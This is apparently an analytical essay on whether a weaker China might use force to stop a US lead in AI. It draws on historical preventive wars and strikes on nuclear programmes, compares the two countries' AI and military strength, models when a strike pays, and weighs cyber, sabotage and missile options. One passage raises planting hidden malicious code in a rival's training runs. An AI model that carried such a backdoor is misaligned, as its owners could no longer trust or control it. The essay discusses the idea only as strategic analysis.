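The preventive motive was strong in 1941, but Japan also had other motives. Its leaders decided on July 2 to advance southward, and the oil embargo was a response to that advance. Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japanese aggression led to sanctions, which led to more aggression. Record concludes that Japan chose war because of pride and the threat of economic destruction.

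The embargo also makes 1941 an imperfect guide to a war over AI. It was weakening the forces Japan already had, since a fleet without oil cannot fight. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips may slow China's AI development, but they do not ground its aircraft or keep its ships in port. A Chinese government could fear the future as much as Tojo did without facing a date after which its existing forces could no longer fight.

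### Japan and Russia, 1904

Japan's earlier war, against Russia, began in a similar way. By early 1904 Japan had bought modern battleships, armored cruisers and torpedoes, which gave it a temporary advantage over the Russian forces in East Asia. The political scientist T. V. Paul (1995) reports in *Time Pressure and War Initiation* that Russia was on course to have at least 12 modern battleships in the Pacific by 1905, against Japan's seven. Russia also planned a much larger army in the region by 1906 or 1907. Many Japanese leaders had wanted to attack in 1895 and again in 1902 but held back because they thought their forces were inadequate.

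Japan expected no better than even odds against Russia, but it wanted only Korea, southern Manchuria and a peace agreement that would secure its position there, according to *The Russo-Japanese War*, a chapter in a history of strategy. Britain had promised in a 1902 treaty to intervene if another power joined Russia, so Japan could expect to fight only one enemy. The war lasted about eighteen months and ended in a US-brokered truce, according to The National Interest's *In 1904, Russia and Japan Went to War*.

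*Planning for War* attributes much of Japan's victory over Russia to Anglo-American diplomacy, the revolution in European Russia, and loans raised in London, Paris and New York. Japanese staff officers preferred to credit their soldiers' courage, and they wrote the bayonet charge into their manuals. The essay argues that this belief influenced the army leaders who later took Japan to war. The victory over Russia may therefore have contributed to Japan's disastrous decision to go to war in 1941.

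### Paul's conditions for an attack by a weaker state

In *Asymmetric Conflicts*, Paul (1994) asks when a state with fewer resources overall would still choose to start a war, assuming that leaders weigh costs and benefits first. In the book's conclusion, Paul rates four factors from 0 to 10 for six such wars and for occasions when the weaker state considered war but did not start one.

| Paul's factor | Japan in 1904 | Japan in 1941 |
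| --- | --- | --- |
| A strategy of limited aims, often a quick gain that the opponent must then reverse | Yes: Korea and southern Manchuria | Yes: Southeast Asia and a defensive ring of islands |
| A short-term offensive advantage | Yes, at sea, until about 1905 | Yes, in the Pacific, until about March 1942 |
| Support from a great power | Strong: Britain would deter others from joining Russia | Weak: Germany was an ally but planned separately |
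| Who holds power at home | A small oligarchy that had held back twice | A government dominated by serving officers |

Paul finds that the limited-aims strategy seems to matter most in explaining why weaker states attack. Japan used this strategy in both 1904 and 1941, so it does not explain why Japan won the first war and lost the second. Japan's great-power support differed more between the two wars. In 1904 its alliance with Britain protected it from a wider war. In 1941 Japan kept its plans secret from Germany and did not formally ask Germany to declare war on the United States until after the attack.

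Japan's opponents also differed. Russia could lose Manchuria, a distant possession, and make peace while it dealt with a revolution. The United States refused to fight the limited war that Japan had planned, and it had the industry to fight an unlimited one. A limited-aims strategy works only if the stronger side agrees to keep the war limited, which the attacker cannot force it to do.

This is a problem for a state that wants to end a rival's lead in AI. An army that seizes territory can dig in, and the opponent must then decide whether retaking it is worth the losses. But destroying data centers gives the attacker nothing to hold, and the owner can start rebuilding them.

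In the 1995 article, Paul adds that a short-term advantage leads to war mainly when leaders believe it is about to disappear. He estimates that this pressure can have a strong influence for about three years at most. A weaker state may feel it more than a stronger one, because it has little to fall back on once the advantage is gone.

Pakistan in 1965 is one of his examples. India had begun a five-year program to build an army of 825,000, and Pakistan had American tanks and fighters that were temporarily better than India's. Foreign Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto argued that India would be too strong to beat once its new ordnance factories reached full production. Pakistan attacked in Kashmir, and the war ended in a ceasefire that left the territory divided as before.

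Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 followed a similar logic. President Anwar Sadat believed that Egypt was at the peak of its strength and would receive no more arms. He wanted to recover the Sinai, which Israel had occupied in 1967, and planned a short war with limited aims.

Cases in which weaker states held back support the argument better than a list of attacks could. Egypt planned to fight in 1971 but put it off, largely because the Soviet Union had not delivered the weapons it had promised. Pakistan stayed out of Kashmir in 1962, when India was losing a war with China, because President Kennedy strongly opposed an attack. Each country had the same enemy and the same grievance when it held back as when it later attacked, but it waited until it had a temporary advantage or until its great-power patron no longer stood in the way.

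Some older cases are less clear examples. *Asymmetric Conflicts* includes Frederick the Great of Prussia, who started the Seven Years' War in 1756 with inferior forces, and the Balkan states that attacked Turkey in 1912 with a smaller combined army and won. Frederick had a preventive motive, since he was trying to forestall a coalition forming against him. The Balkan states mostly saw an opportunity in Turkey's weakness, so theirs was hardly a preventive war.

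### Attacks on nuclear programs

A nuclear program resembles advanced AI in that a rival may want to destroy it before it yields military power. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities, and tested statistically what made this more likely. The risk was higher when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the state with the program was highly autocratic. All three factors concern how threatening the program looks to the rival rather than which side is stronger.

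The table sorts the best-known attacks by relative strength and adds those made since 2000.

| Attack | Attacker's strength | Was the attacker already at war? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allied raids on German-held heavy water production in Norway, 1943 | Stronger, as a coalition | Yes |
| Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Roughly equal | Yes |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Stronger, especially in the air | No |
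| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr reactor, 1984–88 | Roughly equal | Yes |
| United States on Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | Much stronger | Yes |
| Iraq's missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | Weaker | Yes |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Stronger | No |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Stronger | No |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Stronger | No |

By this count the attacker was stronger six times, roughly equal twice and weaker once. The weaker attacker was Iraq, which is a poor precedent because it was already under attack by an American-led coalition and fired missiles at Israel mainly to draw Israel into the war. The attacker was the stronger side in all four cases where it was not already at war.

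The attacker's strength matters in these strikes because it limits the target's retaliation. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 retaliated against Israel with force. Iran did retaliate in 2025, firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and in 2026 its retaliation extended to data centers in the Gulf. Israel and the United States could withstand this because they had better air defenses and could escalate further than Iran. A weaker attacker would have to rely on the target's restraint.

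Even strong attackers may only delay a rival's program. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons program. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice within a year, but a weaker state might not be able to attack again.

Egypt may be the weaker state that came closest to striking a nuclear program in peacetime. President Gamal Abdel Nasser threatened preventive war in 1966 if Israel built nuclear weapons, and Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona in May 1967. Egypt did not bomb the reactor, and historians disagree about how much Dimona contributed to the war that followed in June, which Israel won in six days. Egypt's leaders also probably did not think they were the weaker side before that war.

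### Attacks that stronger states decided against

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers and politicians wanted to use it before the Soviet Union caught up. The government rejected the idea. In NSC-68, a strategy paper from April 1950, officials doubted that an atomic attack would force the Soviet Union to surrender and expected that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Europe and Asia. They also thought most Americans would find a preventive war morally repugnant.

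In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb a month later.

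The Soviet Union may have considered a similar attack in 1969, after its troops clashed with China's on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow struck Chinese nuclear sites. The American response was discouraging, and no attack followed. Historians still argue about whether Moscow intended to attack or only wanted to frighten Beijing into talks. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, so even a successful strike might have brought retaliation.

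In each case, the state that held back was much stronger than its target. It held back because it still had no way to win without unacceptable losses, or because the coming power shift did not look bad enough to justify war. A weaker state would have the same doubts about losses and less strength to offset them. But American officials chose not to attack China in 1964 partly because they thought they could live with a nuclear-armed China, and that reasoning would not apply to a laggard that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

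### Why weaker attackers may be rare in the record

These counts support only limited conclusions because states do not pick their enemies or their moments at random. A weak state that expects to lose will usually give way or look for allies, and it may never discuss an attack seriously enough to leave a document. The wars that do occur disproportionately involve a weaker side that had an unusual advantage or misjudged its chances. Japan in 1941, for example, had a real advantage at sea and misjudged how the Americans would respond.

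This makes it hard to say how often weaker states attack when they have the motive. Paul includes occasions when the weaker side held back, which helps, but the cases still come from rivalries in which war was already a real possibility. Calculating a rate would require a list of all the weaker states that faced a large shift in power against them, including those that never considered fighting, and nobody has compiled one.

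The nuclear cases have a different problem, which is that weaker states had few occasions to strike. Most of the programs that were attacked belonged to states weaker than the rivals that wanted to stop them. Governments that expected an attack could also hide their programs or give them up, so some of the most likely targets are missing from the count.

The closest parallel to a weaker rival facing an AI leader is probably the Manhattan Project. The United States was already the world's leading industrial power when it built the atomic bomb, and every other state was about to fall further behind. Germany and Japan were at war with the United States but did not know how far the project had advanced. Soviet leaders knew a good deal through their spies, but the Soviet Union was an American ally and could not have reached the laboratories anyway. The lack of an attack is therefore little evidence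 of what a weaker rival would do if it knew about such a program, feared it and had the means to hit it.

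## How do the United States and China compare in AI and in military power?

The United States leads China in AI by four to eight months on most estimates from 2026, and its lead in computing power is much larger. China is clearly the weaker military power far from home and has far fewer nuclear weapons, but it may be America's equal near its own coast.

### How far ahead is the United States in AI?

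Evaluators often express the gap in AI as the time since American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, and every model at the frontier by that measure between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 mostly fall in the lower half of that range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In May, Epoch AI found a gap of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A Mozilla report also put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to the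 Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Some of this disagreement is about how to measure the gap. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models improve in jumps from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores between two American models from March and July. The gap is nine months if counted from March and five if counted from July.

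Percentage comparisons made the gap look even smaller for most of 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. On a different measure, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from a range of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

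Since then the United States has widened its lead on at least one prominent index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one in January and 18 points behind in early December. In December, MiniMax-M4 scored 47, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and American companies held all top ten places. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that models carry out as agents. But new models added the last six points, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one in little more than a month.

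The gap between American and Chinese models is fairly small on today's commercial work and larger on the hardest tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Their paper, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warns that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests can't track the gap over several years. When most models do well on an old test, their scores bunch together and show little of the leader's advantage.

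For a lagging country worried that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the hardest tasks probably matter more. According to Huxiu, the new index showed that Chinese models were weak in scientific research and software engineering, the skills a model needs to help build its successor. Huxiu also reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from less than 1% to 26%. If research led by AI speeds up progress, a lead of a few months could grow.

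#### Computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. A country can copy or imitate a good model within months, but it needs chips, electricity and buildings to train the next one and run many copies of it.

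Smuggling has closed only a little of this gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Stewart also cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so a war in the region could damage China's AI industry even if it hurt America's too.

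#### Hacking, open models and robots

American models are well ahead of Chinese ones in hacking. In July, the British and American government evaluators UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released, and found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open-weight model had matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

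These models can do harm despite being behind, because an attacker only needs a model that can get past the target's defenses. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 used security patches that users had not yet received to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

China leads in open-weight models and, according to Stanford's AI Index, in robots and research publications. Its lead in robots may eventually matter for war, because a country that builds machines quickly can use good AI designs sooner. The advantage is modest for now, since robots succeed in only about 12% of real-world tasks, according to the same index.

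| Measure | China | United States | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New AI computing power since 2022 | About 10% | 72% | Wide |
| Hacking test, July 2026 | 32.2% | 76.2% | Wide |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 47 | 65 | Wide and growing |
| Delay between released models, 2026 | 4 to 8 months behind | Ahead | Fairly narrow |
| Percentage comparisons, April to October 2026 | About 3% to 6% behind | Ahead | Narrow |
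| Open-weight models and robots | Ahead | Behind | China leads |

All the model comparisons cover only released systems, so they would miss a lead that an American laboratory had in an unreleased one. Chinese leaders face the same uncertainty, and might assume the gap is wider than the public scores suggest.

### The worldwide military balance

China's official defense budget for 2026 is about $281 billion, according to the website Legis1. The Pentagon estimates that China's real spending in 2024 was 32% to 63% above the official figure. The same margin would bring the 2026 total to between $370 billion and $460 billion, still second to the United States.

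Spending on equipment is much closer. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China bought $158 billion of military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon did, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. One year of higher purchases doesn't make up for the ships, aircraft and bases the United States acquired over decades, but if China keeps buying at this rate, its forces will keep gaining on those of the United States.

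China would have trouble using its forces far from home. In *Peace Disease*, a November report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) find that China has few overseas bases and limited capacity to move troops and supplies by air and sea. They call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel". In an attack across the Pacific, ships that cannot find enemy submarines would be vulnerable for the whole voyage.

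China is trying to fix some of these weaknesses. It is upgrading its base in Djibouti, in East Africa, according to CSIS's *Defense and Military*. It has three aircraft carriers and wants six more by 2035, while the United States has about eleven. China is also developing a new strategic bomber, but the United States already has stealth bombers and is replacing them with a newer type. Even if all its projects succeed, China will probably remain the weaker power worldwide into the 2030s.

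### The balance in the western Pacific

Distance puts the United States at a disadvantage near China. Jones and colleagues consider Chinese forces a particularly serious threat inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and increasingly out to the second, which includes Guam. China can concentrate large numbers of ships, aircraft and missiles there. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China calls the country's buildup "historic" and the United States increasingly vulnerable (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). Egypt Independent reported in early 2025 that American simulations had repeatedly shown US forces struggling to match Chinese forces near China's shores.

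US weapons stocks are also low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the depleted US arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Tucker's *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (2026) says the Pentagon's September progress report to Congress obscured these shortages.

Experts disagree about whether China could take Taiwan. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who led American forces in the Pacific, thinks it can't now and won't be able to soon, mainly because its navy has too few landing ships. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) replies that Blair leaves out civilian ships. China has modified ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles, built mobile bridges to unload ships without a port, and practiced with civilian landing craft. It has also hardened dozens of air bases and expanded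 the missile forces that would try to keep the United States out. Shugart concludes that China may already have a credible path to success, though American intervention would make it far from certain.

#### Would Chinese forces fight well?

The main argument against parity is that China's forces are lower in quality. Jones and colleagues write that Chinese military commanders share authority with political commissars, which could slow decisions and cause confusion in battle. They also expect China to have trouble with joint operations and with targets that planners did not identify in advance. Corruption has led to defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records.

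These problems are hard to measure because Chinese forces have little experience of war. China fought its last major war nearly 50 years ago, against Vietnam, and did relatively poorly (Ma 2026, *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*).

Purges have made the command problem worse. In January 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the body that controls its armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research center, judges in its 2026 *Military Balance* that the vacancies leave serious deficiencies in the command structure, according to Devdiscourse's *China military purge taking toll on command and readiness, study finds*. New commanders may eventually be more honest or capable, but Jones and colleagues worry that China may be choosing them for loyalty.

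A report by the RAND Corporation argues that Chinese forces exist mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) disputes this, noting that China has built up a separate force for internal security, the People's Armed Police, which leaves most of the army free to prepare for war.

The CSIS report is good evidence that China's military has particular weaknesses, but not that it is inferior overall. Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies had concentrated on China's strengths, and they add that the American military would also face serious challenges in a major war. China's difficulty with unplanned targets would matter less in a surprise strike on fixed targets, which can follow a plan, than later in a war. But the parts of a planned strike still have to work together. According to an analysis in War on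 the Rocks, the Pentagon expects in its report that China would struggle to coordinate strikes between services and to assess the damage quickly.

On this evidence, the two militaries appear roughly equal near China's coast, but this is very uncertain. China has the advantage in numbers and would be fighting closer to home, while the United States has more combat experience and better submarines. Nobody knows how these advantages would together affect the outcome of a war.

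### The nuclear balance

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. A July estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) was about 600. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and more than 1,700 deployed, according to SIPRI figures reported by The News. The US stockpile is about six times the size of China's.

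The difference in deployed warheads is greater. Kristensen and Korda think China may have up to 34 with its operational forces and keeps the rest in storage. But they estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States does. The Pentagon believes China has put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos. China has also fitted its submarines with longer-range missiles and is developing an early-warning system. Both would make it harder for an enemy to destroy its arsenal in a surprise attack.

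The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. If the American stockpile stayed the same size, the ratio of American to Chinese warheads would fall from six to one to less than four to one. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have always sized the force according to who they think the main adversary is. By that account, the present buildup is a response to the United States and could stop before China reaches parity, though many people in Washington believe China is rushing to get there.

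The United States is mostly replacing existing nuclear weapons, and the replacements are running late. The new Sentinel land-based missile is at least four years behind schedule, and the first of a new class of missile submarines is about 17 months late. These delays don't shrink the American arsenal, because the older missiles and submarines will stay in service. China will still be the weaker nuclear power in 2030, but it doesn't need as many weapons as the United States to threaten retaliation.

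### Which way is each balance moving?

| Balance | China's position today | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Behind | Narrowed until about October 2026; the American lead has since grown on at least one index |
| Military, worldwide | Weaker | Slowly toward China |
| Military, western Pacific | Roughly equal | Toward China, though the United States could rebuild its arsenals |
| Nuclear | Weaker | Toward China |

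The mismatch is therefore clearest in a war across the Pacific, where China could not easily reach most American data centers, and weakest around Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

China also has more reason to wait than a classic declining state such as Japan in 1941, which faced a naval balance that worsened with every month of delay. China's conventional and nuclear forces are growing, so if AI did not change the balance in the meantime, China would be better placed to fight in five years than it is today.

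The earlier model can show how much this matters. Suppose again that a state has a 30% chance of winning now, that war costs 0.2 of everything at stake, and that δ is 0.95, so attacking now is worth 2. If the state waits a year, it keeps half of what is at stake for that year, which is worth 0.5. It can then attack with a new chance of winning, p₂, unless the AI shift has arrived first and left it with nothing. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth

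0.5 + 0.95(1 − q)(p₂ − 0.2)/0.05.

Waiting is better than attacking now if this is more than 2.

| Chance of winning next year | The state waits if the AI shift's chance of arriving within the year is |
| --- | --- |
| 25% (forces in decline) | Never low enough |
| 30% (no change) | Below 21% |
| 35% (forces improving) | Below 47% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the rows differ greatly. A state in military decline attacks now even if it is sure the AI shift won't come this year. A state that gains five points a year can accept almost a one-in-two risk that the shift comes this year before it prefers to attack. It would accept a higher risk if it thought it might never have to fight or might catch up in AI.

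This reason to wait could weaken, because the shortage of American weapons may not last. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a two-year effort to rebuild the arsenal. If Beijing expected that effort to succeed, it might see its best chance around Taiwan as temporary, and Paul links this kind of pressure to attacks by weaker states. But China has also just purged its top commanders, which gives it good reason to wait while their replacements settle in.

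AI could remove China's reason to delay a war while its military grows. China is gaining conventional strength by building ships and missiles, so waiting improves its odds only while those weapons remain useful. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would soon make these weapons obsolete, they would no longer expect another year of building to improve China's odds.

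## Could a militarily weaker China stop American AI development by force?

To slow American AI development by force, China would have to disable enough of the computers, power supplies, factories or models that development depends on, and then endure American retaliation. A state might manage this even if it would probably lose a war, so its chance of winning does not reliably predict whether it would try.

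Experts disagree about how hard it would be for China to stop American AI development by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that races toward superintelligence, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

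### When is a strike worth the risk?

Let s be the chance that a strike stops the power shift. Let H be the share of everything at stake that the laggard can expect if the shift is stopped, and L its share if the shift goes ahead. Let R be the loss it expects from retaliation, also as a share of everything at stake. By striking, the laggard can expect sH + (1 − s)L − R. By doing nothing, it can expect L. Striking is therefore better when

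s(H − L) > R.

Suppose s is 0.5, H is 0.4 and L is 0.05. The gain from striking is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.175, so the laggard attacks if it expects to lose less than 17.5% of everything at stake to retaliation. In the earlier model, a state with a 20% chance of winning stayed at peace even when war did fairly little damage, but the same state might find this strike worthwhile.

But that calculation holds only if success is permanent. If the strike only delays the shift by n years, the laggard gets H during the delay and L afterward, and its gain falls to s(H − L)(1 − δⁿ). With δ at 0.95 and a delay of two years, the gain is 0.175 × 0.0975, or about 0.017, which is about a tenth of the original figure.

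A delay is worth more if the laggard can use it to catch up. If c is the chance that it catches up and keeps H permanently, the gain is s(H − L)[1 − (1 − c)δⁿ].

| Length of delay | Gain if the laggard cannot catch up | Gain with a 30% chance of catching up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| 2 years | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| 5 years | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 10 years | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| Permanent | 0.175 | 0.175 |

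A two-year delay with a 30% chance of catching up is worth almost as much as a ten-year delay with no chance of catching up, so the size of the American lead matters a great deal to China. A delay of a year or two might let China close a gap of four to eight months in released models, but probably not a sevenfold gap in computing power.

All these gains are small compared with the losses from a major war. If the laggard would lose 60% of everything at stake in such a war, it can accept a 29% risk of starting one with a strike that permanently ends the shift. If the strike only delays the shift by two years, it can accept a risk of about 3%, or 11% if it also has a chance of catching up. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a laggard that can only delay its rival needs to be very confident that the conflict will stay limited.

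A militarily weaker laggard is at a disadvantage on both s and R. As in the attacks on nuclear programs, a stronger attacker can strike again after the target rebuilds, which raises s, and can better withstand retaliation, which lowers R.

Covert attacks reduce this disadvantage. Their success depends more on skill and access than on ships and aircraft, and the target can retaliate only if it knows whom to blame. If the attacker has a one-in-five chance of exposure, its expected loss is a fifth of what it would be after an open attack. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that when an attacker has little enough to lose, even a tiny chance of success may be reason to try. If s is only 0.05, for example, the prospect of permanent success would still justify an expected loss of up to 0.0175.

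### How much would an attacker have to destroy?

The computers that train advanced AI are in large buildings that cannot move. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, describes plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. It warns that a few dozen such campuses could come to support a significant share of economic activity. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's analysis of the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues, also describes computing power as very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

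Mazarr's count of hundreds of targets can still be right even if only a handful of sites are training the most advanced models at any one time. If an attack destroyed those sites, their owners could move the work to other data centers. To prevent that, the attacker would also have to hit many sites that were not doing frontier training when the attack began. Copies of the models, and the knowledge of how to build them, would probably survive the attack.

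The length of the delay also depends on how fast the United States is adding computing power. Suppose its capacity doubles every year, so that over the next year it installs as much as it owns today. If an attack destroyed half of the existing capacity but new chips kept arriving on schedule, the country would return to its earlier level in about seven months. If the attack destroyed all of it, the country would need a year. After a total loss, it would still be behind where it would have been without the attack, but the gap would shrink to about five months by the end of the second year.

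Real recovery would probably be slower, because new chips are useless without buildings, cooling and electricity. But the example shows why destroying data centers alone may not cause a long delay while the United States is expanding its computing capacity so quickly. An attacker that wanted a delay of several years would probably also have to interrupt the supply of chips.

#### Could a limited attack force a pause?

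A strike could also succeed by persuading the United States to slow down. Delaney suggests that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that Washington might prefer a deal. China could make a deal more attractive by offering to limit its own AI development. If China kept racing while attacking American projects, the United States would be more likely to escalate.

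Using limited attacks to force a negotiation is the most promising strategy for a weaker China, because the attacks need to do only enough damage to start talks. China could begin with minor attacks and increase the pressure gradually, showing how seriously it took the threat from American AI. But American leaders might refuse to negotiate because they thought giving in would look weak or that China was bluffing. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 hoping that a stronger opponent would choose to settle, but the attack had the opposite effect.

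### What means could China use?

Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear attacks, and counts a campaign as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The table compares three classes of non-nuclear attack. Its entries are rough judgments because no state is known to have tried to stop a major AI program in any of these ways.

| Means | Reach | Likely delay | Attribution | Risk of escalation |
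| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Worldwide | Days to months, unless the attacker can keep getting in | Often slow and uncertain | Lower, but it rises with the damage |
| Covert sabotage | Wherever agents or proxies can operate | Weeks to months at each site | Uncertain at first, easier after repeated attacks | Moderate, or high if people die |
| Conventional long-range strike | Good near China, poor in the continental United States | Months to years at each site | Almost immediate | Very high |

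#### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks suit a weaker state because they depend little on distance or naval strength. They are also the least provocative option. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, while an open strike on civilian AI projects would break with established practice.

It is less clear that a cyberattack could cause a long delay, and Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about this. Engineers can usually restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, so an attacker would have to do lasting damage or break in again repeatedly.

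Sabotage that made the United States distrust its own models could have longer-lasting effects. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the affected models for sensitive military work, which it would have to do to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even a false claim could force a long search for the code.

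China's prospects for such an attack may get worse as American AI improves. China's best models did much worse than American ones in July's hacking test, although skilled people and stolen information can make up some of the difference. Fearon thinks a leap in AI's ability to attack computer systems would probably bring a leap in its ability to defend them. If the leader's AI could find and fix weaknesses first, a rival relying on cyberattack would have reason to act early, before it could be sure the threat was real.

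#### Covert sabotage

Sabotage can hit targets that a state's missiles and aircraft cannot reach. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But Ukraine was already fighting Russia, so being caught could not start a war. China would have to hide its role or risk starting one.

A sabotage campaign becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. Mueller points out that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also have smaller effects. To delay the whole American AI sector for six months, saboteurs would probably have to attack several companies in different places. If the United States had a 10% chance of tracing each attack, independent of the others, it would have a 65% chance of tracing at least one of ten.

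Delaney also lists repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers, which he considers more severe than sabotaging data centers. The researchers' expertise is spread among rival companies, so even several killings might not stop the work. An American president would also find it very hard not to respond.

#### Conventional long-range strike

Missiles could do much more physical damage, but China's weakness far from home matters most for this kind of attack. Mueller thinks it is safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and notes that few could bomb them at all. He adds that crippling the industry would take more than a few small strikes with low casualties. An attack large enough to work would therefore almost certainly bring a major response.

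The Modern War Institute article also argues that geography protects most American data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks, because they are in the country's interior. An article in War on the Rocks counters that distance no longer guarantees any data center's safety, now that Ukraine has hit Moscow and Iran has hit sites in the Gulf. But both attackers were much closer to their targets than China is to Texas, so these cases are weak evidence about strikes across the Pacific.

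Delaney also argues that if China fired conventionally armed DF-41 or DF-5B missiles, which can reach the United States, Washington might not be able to tell that the warheads were conventional. The United States could mistake an attack on data centers for the start of a nuclear war, and China might hold back for that reason.

The Pentagon reported in 2023 that China might be exploring conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. These would give China another way to reach American data centers, but American leaders could not be sure that the incoming warheads were conventional. Warning satellites can detect a launch but cannot identify the warhead, and American leaders might not believe China's assurance that the attack was not nuclear.

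### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran has provided the clearest test so far of what a weaker state can do to AI infrastructure. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, Iran retaliated against military bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On March 1, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged the site.

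Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services disrupted.

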